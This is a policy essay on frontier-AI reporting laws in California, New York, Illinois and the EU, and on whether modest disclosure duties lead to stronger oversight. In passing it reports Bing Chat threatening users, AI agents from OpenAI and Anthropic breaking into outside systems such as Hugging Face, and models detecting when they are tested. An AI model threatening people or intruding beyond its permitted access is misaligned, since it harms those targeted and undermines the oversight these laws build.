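# Information-gathering and incident-reporting powers as a first step toward AI oversight

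## Why AI oversight began with duties to report

In the United States, the first laws on the most advanced AI systems mostly require companies to give the government information. The earliest is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report certain accidents to the state, but gives the state very little power to set safety standards for them or stop a release. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The preference for reporting grew largely out of the governor's veto of SB 1047, a considerably stronger bill that California's legislature had passed a year before SB 53.

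### What developers know

These laws concern frontier models, the most capable foundation models of their time. A foundation model is an AI system trained on a very broad body of data so that it can do many different tasks, such as writing, programming and analysing images. Capability is awkward to measure in a statute, so lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation that goes into training. SB 53, archived online as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the original run. This test is convenient because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, but it is indirect, since two models trained with the same amount of computation may differ a good deal in what they can do.

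The company that trains such a model knows what data went into it, what its own tests found before release, which safeguards it tried, and how its staff and customers use it. Outsiders learn what the company chooses to publish, which is often little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws on an index that scored 14 major developers for transparency in 2024. On average, they scored 47% for information about risks, 31% for the measures taken against them, and 15% for what happens once a model is in use. Even the evidence that the dangers were growing came mostly from the developers. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

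Developers do not know everything, though. Bommasani and colleagues described the methods for testing models as immature and noted that models can often detect when someone is testing them. They thought developers alone were "simply inadequate" to understand the risks. So a government that asks developers for what they know will get valuable but incomplete information, and only an outsider is likely to notice some of the gaps.

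The older cases in the same report explain why Bommasani and colleagues did not want to rely on goodwill. Tobacco manufacturers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Oil companies modelled global warming fairly accurately but publicly called such projections speculative. The tobacco companies' knowledge came out only through lawsuits, which ended in a large settlement in 1998. Bommasani and colleagues added that they were not attributing the same motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency. The comparison is based on the companies' position. A firm that earns money from a product and also holds the best research on its dangers has great influence over what everyone else believes about it.

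### SB 1047 and the veto

California first tried to gather information and impose safety duties in a single law. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the bill, and both houses had passed it by 29 August 2024. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, and some costly modified versions of them.

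The bill's duties would have applied throughout a model's life. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that set out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. (The shutdown duty covered only training runs and copies under the developer's control, not copies that others had already downloaded.) Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, or other comparably serious harms. The bill prohibited release if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked each developer's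 compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that means up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a repeat. A court could also issue an injunction requiring or prohibiting specific actions. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the regulations on which models the law covered and how auditors had to work.

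Under SB 1047, the developer would still have judged a model's risk, and the state could have challenged that judgement in court. Unlike a licensing law, the bill did not require an official to approve a model before its release.

The bill split the industry, and several of the largest developers fought it hard, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system would be used, so it would apply strict rules to trivial functions of a large model and none to risky functions of a small one. He wrote that regulation had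 to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and he did not think this bill did.

He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also accepted that California might have to act without the federal government. Wiener was still dissatisfied, and Legal Dive quoted his reply that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers.

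Newsom's objections to the burden of SB 1047's duties, and to the thin evidence behind them, seem to have weighed more than his objection to its scope. A year after vetoing SB 1047, he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If his main objection had been that SB 1047 covered only big models, he should have objected to SB 53 too. He could have accepted the same focus in SB 53 because a more modest law creates less false security. But the two bills differ more in what they require of developers than in their scope.

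### "Trust but verify"

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted leading AI researchers to advise the state, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the resulting working group. Its final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, came out on 17 June 2025.

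The group's principle was "trust but verify". It held that the state should rely on developers, who understand their technology best, to describe their risks and safeguards, and that people with no stake in the product should be able to check those descriptions. The group endorsed no particular bill, but it recommended public disclosure of safety practices and tests, legal protection for employees who report dangers and for outside researchers who look for flaws, and a system for reporting incidents to the government.

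Bommasani and colleagues borrowed the idea of incident reporting from aviation, medicine and road safety, where regulators learn about hazards that nobody thought to list in advance. A government setting up such a system has to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must file one and who gets to read it. They advised starting with a narrow set of harms and widening it with experience, since too broad a definition buries the important reports. They also warned that companies in other fields often fail to report even where the law requires it, and that an agency needs staff to investigate the reports it receives. They regarded incident reporting that met these conditions as a first step toward judging the costs and benefits of further regulation.

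Senator Scott Wiener turned the recommendations into a bill within weeks. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, his press release of July 2025, said that the new SB 53 would write into law the commitments that leading developers had already made voluntarily. That month *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, still described yearly outside audits as a means of verification, starting in 2030 to give a profession of AI auditors time to form. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), showed that by September the audits had been removed, one of a series of cuts to meet opponents' objections. Newsom signed the reduced bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

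### The evidence dilemma

The choice of reporting rests on an argument about timing that the working group took from the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI develops faster than evidence about it accumulates. A government that acts on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but one that waits for better evidence may leave society unprepared or act too late to prevent harm, particularly if capabilities advance suddenly.

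Newsom's working group has a successor of sorts in a Carnegie Endowment project under Scott Singer, one of the lead writers of the 2025 report. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026), writing with Singer and a dozen others, restated the dilemma in November 2026 and sharpened its first half, warning that a premature response risks *entrenching* a bad policy. This is a more serious worry than ineffectiveness, because a useless rule does little harm if lawmakers can drop it the next year, but one that companies, agencies and courts have built around may stay in place after everyone has stopped believing in it.

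Early decisions about the internet proved hard to reverse. Its designers wrote their protocols for a small circle of users who trusted one another. By 1976, specialists were writing about how difficult such systems were to secure. In 1988 a student released a program meant only to count the machines online, and within a day it had compromised between 5 and 10% of them. The authorities prosecuted the student but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and by the time the internet had become a commercial network, securing its foundations was expensive. Bommasani and colleagues told this story as a reason to act while a policy window is open. It also supports caution, because the lasting problems came from an early decision that looked sensible at the time.

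A duty to report looks like a way to avoid regulating either too early or too late. It costs a developer relatively little, because much of the information already exists inside the company. If the risks turn out to be small, the government hasn't banned anything useful. If they turn out to be large, it has a record to work from when it writes stronger rules. Ziosi et al. claim that SB 53 aims to "alleviate" this dilemma, which seems the right word because reporting only partly addresses it. Reporting limits the harm of acting too early, but it does much less about the harm of waiting. A report protects people only if somebody acts on it, and a gradual build-up of reports helps least if AI advances suddenly.

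Bommasani and colleagues expected disclosure to have some effect of its own, because companies may compete to improve their safety practices if those practices can be compared. They also counted simulations, tests and historical comparison as evidence, so governments would not have to wait for accidents, just as one can predict what a nuclear weapon would do to a city without watching it happen. Still, nine years passed between Volvo's modern seat belt and the American requirement to fit belts in new cars, and they doubted that society would have nearly as long with AI.

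### Five levels of power

A five-level scale of public powers shows how far a reporting law is from control over an industry. At level 1, a public body knows who the companies are, as when a town requires its restaurants to register. At level 2, it receives disclosures and reports, such as the safety defects that American carmakers report to the federal road-safety agency. At level 3, it can compel and check information, as a health inspector can by opening a restaurant's refrigerator instead of asking what is in it. At level 4, it sets binding standards, such as the 7.5-inch limit on the height of a household stair in California's building standards. At level 5, it can approve, refuse or stop an activity, as when a manufacturer must register a pesticide with the federal environmental agency before selling it.

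The first three levels are information powers. Levels 4 and 5 are substantive authority, the power to decide what a company may do. A law can include part of one level and omit part of another, as both Californian texts do.

| Level of power | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Know who the companies are | No register, but a compliance statement to the attorney general within 30 days of first release | No register; companies become known through what they publish and file |
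| 2. Receive disclosures and reports | Published safety protocol; incident reports within 72 hours | Published safety framework and model reports; incident reports, normally within 15 days |
| 3. Compel and check information | Yearly outside audit; attorney general could demand unredacted protocol and audit report | No audit; a ban on materially false statements |
| 4. Set binding standards | Duty of reasonable care; compulsory shutdown capability; binding rules for audits | No state safety standard; a large developer must follow the framework it wrote itself |
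| 5. Approve, refuse or stop | No prior approval; a ban on release at unreasonable risk, which a court could enforce | None |

SB 1047 would have required developers to build a shutdown capability, a level 4 requirement on the scale. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required them only to disclose whether they had one, which is level 2. The enacted law does not include shutdown capability in its list of topics that a safety framework must address.

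Few of the people behind SB 53 regard it as the end point. Ziosi and the other writers called it a critical first step that should not be the last. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems, Newsom asked state agencies how California might require a shutdown capability after all, CalMatters reported. A separate and largely historical question is whether reporting laws reliably lead from powers at levels 1 and 2 to powers at levels 4 and 5, and do so soon enough to matter.

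## What a regulatory foothold is and the argument for it

A regulatory foothold is a deliberately modest law that its supporters expect to strengthen later. In AI oversight, it is a law that creates information powers but little or no substantive authority. Most supporters want stronger powers only if the information shows a need for them.

A reporting law counts as a foothold if its backers expected to strengthen it, even if nobody ever did. A law that grew without anyone having planned the growth does not count. If only the laws that grew counted, footholds would work every time by definition.

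It can be hard to tell what people expected from a law, because legislators support the same law for different reasons. The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, note that institutions can arise from "ambiguous compromises" between people who agree on a means but want different things from it. A company may accept a duty to report in the hope that no further regulation will follow, while the bill's sponsor hopes that it will. The best evidence is what the sponsors said when they passed the law and what later steps its text provides for.

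### Three things a foothold resembles

Some people want disclosure for its own sake, not as a step toward further powers. Shortly after the veto of SB 1047, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) presented a joint proposal by a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed about that bill. They wanted developers to publish their safety cases, the arguments for why a model will not cause a catastrophe. Scientists and the public would read these documents and object to any weaknesses, but no regulator's approval would be required. If the disclosures revealed a serious danger and no legislature ever added a power, supporters of a foothold would have failed, while supporters of the joint proposal could still be content if outside criticism had made developers more careful.

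A symbolic law, passed to quiet public demand, is harder to tell apart from a regulatory foothold because both look equally weak. One useful sign is whether anyone is responsible for making the law work. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), the law does not assign enforcement to a particular agency or discuss audits, a case of "high aspirations coupled with low enforcement". SB 53 does somewhat better because Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, must review the incident reports that developers file and, from 2027, send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary every year.

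A law can provide a foothold in some parts and be symbolic in others, and parts of SB 53 have been criticised as symbolic. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) generally approves of the law but also calls these protections "quite limited", because they apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. The new provision does not protect an engineer who discovers a danger outside her own duties.

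A regulatory foothold also differs from a trial with a fixed end. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) calls SB 53 California's "experiment" in governing frontier AI, but the reviews and reports the law requires recur every year from 2027, with no final year. A trial lapses unless its supporters find a majority to renew it. Opponents of an ordinary law need a majority to repeal it, which is a considerable advantage for anyone who hopes to add to the law later.

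### Labels, securities and a voluntary accord

Nutrition labels do not meet the definition of a regulatory foothold. They are meant to work by letting shoppers compare products and choose between them. American food regulators could also act against unsafe ingredients long before they required the modern label, so the label was not a step toward that power.

The US Securities Act of 1933 fails it for a different reason: the same law created both the disclosure duty and the power to stop an offering. The act requires a company that offers new securities to the public to file a statement about its business and finances, and it lets the regulator halt the offering if the statement is materially false or incomplete. This is a level 5 power, though a narrow one, since a company that honestly describes a terrible investment may still sell it. O’Reilly's *You Can’t Regulate What You Don’t Understand*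 uses corporate financial reporting as a model for AI disclosure, which it calls a crucial first step. The comparison makes AI disclosure look stronger than it is, because a true equivalent would let the state block a model's release if its safety report was false, and SB 53 gives nobody that power.

At the end of September 2026, AI executives met President Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the companies signed a voluntary accord there covering internal controls and an external auditor. On paper, the accord goes further than SB 53, which requires no audit. But it is not a foothold, because it imposes no legal duty and gives no public body any power. It might still prepare the way for one,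 since SB 53 itself turned voluntary commitments into law.

SB 53 meets the definition, although its text gives limited support for expecting stronger powers later. The legislature found that "additional legislation may be needed" (AGORA's copy) for models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, that may become dangerous in future. Such legislation would extend the law to more companies rather than strengthen powers over those already covered. Under the law's review clause, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The clause does not require it to consider whether developers' duties are strong enough. The expectation of stronger powers comes mainly from the law's supporters outside the legislature.

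### The case for seeking evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the most developed argument for starting with information-gathering. It responds to calls for strong evidence before any strict regulation. Newsom made such a call in his veto message, and seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, asked for a high evidentiary standard before "highly committal policy".

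Casper and his co-authors replied that the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also difficult to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented accident before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the tenth ended in disaster. A government that waits for evidence will therefore tend to neglect the risks that are hardest to see.

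Their solution depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, for example, while a required nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule helps produce the missing knowledge and, if it turns out to be unnecessary, has mostly just created some paperwork.

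"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 policy objectives for gathering evidence about AI, including registration of models, risk assessments by developers and by outsiders, records of computing resources, documentation of any shutdown procedures, and incident reporting. By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, and the United States had fully adopted one, the creation of a government institute for AI.

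They also argued that some of the evidence won't exist unless the law requires companies to record it. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, since an opponent may read the document to a jury. A duty to document risks means companies can't leave them unrecorded, and it can make developers more careful if courts may compare one company's records with another's. A reporting law can therefore be useful even before officials study the reports.

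When critics called the 15 objectives a slippery slope, Casper and colleagues answered that stronger rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers to adopt them. They did not predict that it would. This claim is weaker than the full foothold argument, which helps explain its broad appeal. People who disagree about how much evidence a strict rule needs can still agree to collect more. Four months later, the California working group, whose members included Bommasani and Li, recommended much of the same list.

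Winter and Bullock go further and probably give the fullest statement of the foothold argument. They want governments to avoid overregulation for now but prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They would start with information duties and add independent audits once those duties are working. Their main reason for starting early is that it takes years to hire experts and set up secure ways to test models and share information. A government that begins only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late. They would have governments spend almost without limit on this preparation and hold back only on measures that slow innovation.

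They also give an example of how quickly a detailed rule can become outdated. SB 1047 used a training-cost threshold of $100 million. Within months of the vote on it, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

Winter and Bullock urge people who favour much stricter regulation to support information duties anyway, because stricter proposals have no realistic chance in the near future. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) calls information powers "foundational building blocks" and says that even someone who thinks them insufficient should prefer them to the status quo. That preference makes sense only if the weak law does not make a strong one less likely. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. They use this to argue against strict early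 rules, but a weak early rule could be hard to change too.

Others would introduce the duty to file reports and build the capacity to use them at the same time. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, considers reporting as part of a broader regulatory regime that gives officials the resources to analyse what they receive. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advised the government to begin with incidents in the public sector and to build a team that can investigate them.

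### The argument in six premises

Supporters seldom set out the whole argument in one place. It has six steps, and evidence could refute any of them.

1. A modest law can pass where a stronger one would fail. Newsom's treatment of SB 1047 and SB 53 fits this. The premise would be wrong if reporting bills failed about as often as stronger ones, or if legislatures in similar circumstances passed strong laws at the first attempt. There is already one awkward case. The Biden administration proposed a federal reporting rule that, by Winter and Bullock's estimate, would have cost about five companies one email each every few months. It was abandoned after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

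2. Companies report the events that matter. Serious incidents that become public without anyone having reported them to the state would count against this, whether the company broke the law or the law did not cover the event. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the Institute for Law & AI wrote that OpenAI might not be legally required to disclose the breach.

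3. A public body turns the reports into knowledge it can use. This fails if the reports go unread, or if officials cannot name anything they learned or did differently because of them. Winter and Bullock have doubts about this step at state level. They think state governments generally lack the capacity to process detailed, sensitive reports and would rather leave such reporting to the federal government.

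4. If that knowledge shows a need, lawmakers add stronger powers. The condition makes this premise difficult to refute, because a law may have stayed weak simply because nothing alarming turned up. The telling cases are those in which reports revealed a serious danger and no new power followed. It would also count against the premise if stronger powers arrived just as often where no reporting law had come first.

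5. The weak law does not block the stronger one. Contrary evidence would be legislators or companies who cite the existing duty as a reason to reject a new one, or experiments in which a weak measure reduces support for a strong one.

6. The stronger powers come in time. They do not if the harm arrives first, and the premise becomes doubtful if older reporting laws usually took decades to grow. Even the first stage can be slow. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

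The argument depends on all six premises being true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all of them held would be 0.8^6, or about 26%. They are surely not independent, since a capable agency, for example, would make the third, fourth and sixth all more likely. The figure only illustrates how several plausible steps can lead to a doubtful conclusion.

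The first and fifth premises deserve more scrutiny than their share of the argument suggests, because more harm follows if they are false. If the first is false and a strong law could have passed, or if the fifth is false and the weak law blocks a later one, the foothold leaves the public worse protected than it would otherwise have been. If reports do not arrive, or officials learn nothing from them, the state has wasted some effort but is otherwise roughly where it began.

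### How weak rules change

Political science offers some support for the fourth premise. Mahoney and Thelen argue that institutions often change through small steps, and describe several ways this happens. In layering, people who cannot remove the old rules add new ones on top of or beside them. In conversion, the rules stay formally the same, but people reinterpret them and use them for a new purpose.

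California added to its AI rules in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on independent audits. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that SB 813 sets up a framework for auditing AI systems against state law, and that AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and standards for their independence. The two laws restore part of what legislators cut from SB 53 a year earlier.

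The best example of conversion comes from American civil rights law. The 1964 law that created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission nearly failed, and Mahoney and Thelen describe the compromise that passed as "weak in the extreme, more or less by design". The commission's officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges interpreted the law broadly. The result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. The precedent is encouraging, but the commission had organised allies who wanted the law expanded and courts willing to help.

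Mahoney and Thelen expect layering where opponents can block changes to the old rules and officials have little freedom in interpreting them. Conversion needs more freedom for officials and weaker opponents. SB 53 looks closer to the conditions for layering. Large companies have helped to defeat or weaken bills in California, and the statute itself sets most of the duties. Cal OES's express power to make regulations concerns which federal reporting rules a developer may follow instead of the state's. If SB 53 leads to stronger powers, they will more likely come from new legislation than from a bold reading of the present text.

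The theory supports the argument for a foothold less strongly than it may seem to. Opponents of a system can add layers too. European conservatives who could not dismantle public pensions added voluntary private ones, hoping these would gradually replace them. A law can also weaken while its text stays the same, which Mahoney and Thelen call drift. If dangerous models come to need less than 10^26 operations to train, SB 53 will not cover them unless the legislature acts on the yearly review. Gradual change can also be very slow. Mahoney and Thelen's opening example is the British House of Lords, which successive governments reformed in 1911, 1958 and 2000.

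### "Disclosure of intentions"

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* takes the opposing view, that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It scores the law against ten principles on a four-level scale, rating three as partial, five (including safety) as vague and two as absent. It calls for demonstrated capabilities, verified compliance and institutions that can secure both.

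A developer could obey SB 53 completely and still release a dangerous model. It writes the framework it must follow, including the thresholds at which a risk counts as serious, and it may relax that framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Other critics deny that more evidence is needed. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* argues that the warning signs are already about as strong as they are likely to get before the first catastrophe. If that is right, a law that mainly gathers evidence takes time the government should spend on protection.

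Supporters of SB 53 mostly accept that it does not make models safe, but they don't see this as an objection because they regard the law as a foundation for later rules. Ziosi et al. call it only a first step and name some of what is missing, including a stronger system for evaluating models and a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

This is a fair reply to anyone who judges SB 53 as a finished system. But it defends the law by what is supposed to follow, so it is only as strong as the last three premises. Supporters of any weak law could also make the same argument indefinitely, unless they say in advance what the next step is and when it should have happened by. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said it was still too early to assess in detail how the new transparency laws would affect companies' risk management or the risks themselves. Supporters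 could reasonably say the same for a few years, but hardly for ten.

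## What the present AI laws oblige developers to disclose

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers of the most capable AI models to disclose safety information. California's SB 53 is the only state law of the three already in force. New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) and most of Illinois SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Both took much of their wording from SB 53. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a different structure and much stronger powers behind it.

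### Who has to comply

The three American laws cover almost exactly the same companies. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the amended text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, uses SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Both laws also use California's second category, the large frontier developer, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. That figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory that belongs to a big company counts as large.

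New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, largely regardless of where the company has its headquarters. A business that only uses another company's model, or builds an application on it, has no duties under the law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* explains.

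Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish a short report on each new model, but the main penalty clauses of all three laws name only large developers. If a start-up with $300 million in revenue trained a frontier model and concealed an accident, it would break the law, but the attorney general could not seek a penalty under that law. This gap matters little while frontier training remains too expensive for most small companies, but it would matter more if training costs fell.

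The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 training operations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the whole European market. The Act has no revenue test. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not.

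### What developers must publish

The main document that the American laws require a large developer to publish is its frontier AI framework, which describes how the company manages catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, the safeguards those thresholds trigger, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the use of outside evaluators. The developer must review it every year. New York's version is slightly more demanding because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while SB 53 requires a description only of how it "approaches" each one.

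None of the three laws prescribes the answers, so a company that rarely uses outside evaluators could probably comply by saying so.

The second public document is a transparency report, due no later than a new model's release. A smaller developer's report is short, covering details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders were involved in them. It can put all this in the system card that companies often already publish with a new model, so the extra work is modest.

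Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the complete version for five years. But none of the three laws expressly entitles an official to see it. The state can punish materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but they will be harder to find without the full documents.

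Illinois will be slower than the others because its framework duty starts only in 2028, a year after the rest of its law. It also adds a small requirement that developers provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which may help researchers.

The EU requires developers to disclose less to the public but more to regulators. The AI Act requires them to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but not a safety framework. They must also give the Commission's AI Office technical documentation on a model when it asks. In 2025 the Commission accepted a code of practice as a way to show compliance. Under the code, developers send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

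### What goes to the state in confidence

All three American laws require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless another schedule applies. Internal use means running a model inside the company, perhaps to write code or help with research, often before the public has heard of it. These summaries may be the most valuable documents in the system, because the laws give officials no other regular source of information about unreleased models.

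In California, the developer may choose another reasonable schedule and need only inform Cal OES, while in New York and Illinois the agency has to agree. New York's financial regulator has set a deadline of 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so summaries for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April.

The deadlines for reporting accidents differ more. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The periods also start at different points. California's begins when the developer discovers the incident, which leaves room for argument about when during an investigation that happened. New York's begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first. Illinois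 uses only the reasonable-belief test. A company therefore can't extend the deadline in New York or Illinois by putting off its conclusion.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In New York, the developer must still file the 72-hour report with the state (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). The public can also report suspected incidents in all three states. The three laws define an incident in the same narrow way, so the shorter deadlines speed up reporting but do not make more events reportable.

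The EU requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its code of practice sets the deadline for a first report at 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. The public will see anonymised totals in yearly reports, which begin in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

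Employees are another source of information for the state, though not under the RAISE Act, which has no whistleblower provisions. California's SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates for the employee, according to the text in AGORA's archive. Illinois's SB 315 requires the same, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents this as an improvement on California. Illinois does add protection for covered employees who take their concerns to the agency that receives incident reports.

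### Registration in New York

New York is the first of the three states to build a register of frontier developers. The act forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. Developers file the statement with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS).

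A disclosure statement covers the following:

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business
- its principal address and its offices in New York
- its owners, meaning everyone with at least 5% of a private company now or in the past five years, or at least 50% of a publicly traded one
- three people who can receive inquiries from the government

The company has to renew the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

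This is a register of companies, whereas Casper and colleagues had recommended registering models. Nothing on New York's list requires a developer to say which models it has or is training, but DIGIT could ask, since the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The contacts must receive inquiries, although the act does not expressly oblige them to answer.

Registration is also weaker than a licence. A developer may not operate without filing a statement, but the act gives DIGIT no power to reject the statement because a model is dangerous. This puts registration at level 1 on the scale of powers.

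Developers have been able to file since the state opened an online portal on 10 November 2026. Infobae reported that they must register by 1 January 2027, so none was late as of 4 December. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed.

Large developers will pay for the office in pro rata shares. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian report on the launch, put the state's budget for implementing the act at $10.4 million, for computer systems and staff. If five companies split a bill of that size equally, each would owe about $2.1 million, roughly twice the maximum penalty for a first violation. The actual shares may differ, since the act doesn't specify how to calculate them and some of the budget presumably covers setup. Still, the arrangement costs taxpayers little, which removes one reason for a later legislature to close the office.

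DIGIT is very new. On 21 September, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that DIGIT had made its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. DFS staff with experience in cybersecurity and technology regulation were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were to follow.

Illinois will also require registration from 1 January 2027, with yearly renewal and similar fees. Its legislators seem to have copied New York's clause rather closely, because both laws penalise anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing, and neither defines that term. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the criteria for high capability, or after they learn that it will. The Commission publishes a list of these models.

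### Penalties and who imposes them

New York's law gives the attorney general and the Department of Financial Services (DFS) different roles in enforcement, but accounts of the law disagree about who punishes violations. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that in all three states only the attorney general can enforce the law, while Davis Wright Tremaine says DFS has broad enforcement authority.

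The attorney general handles serious violations and can sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. A court can then fine the developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These are maximums, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the fines as "starting at" $1 million.

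DIGIT handles registration. After notice and a hearing, it can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file its statement or correct false information, and recover unpaid fees. The act does not let DIGIT fine a company for concealing an accident. It has to rely on the attorney general for that, and the act directs it to consider passing incident reports to her. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

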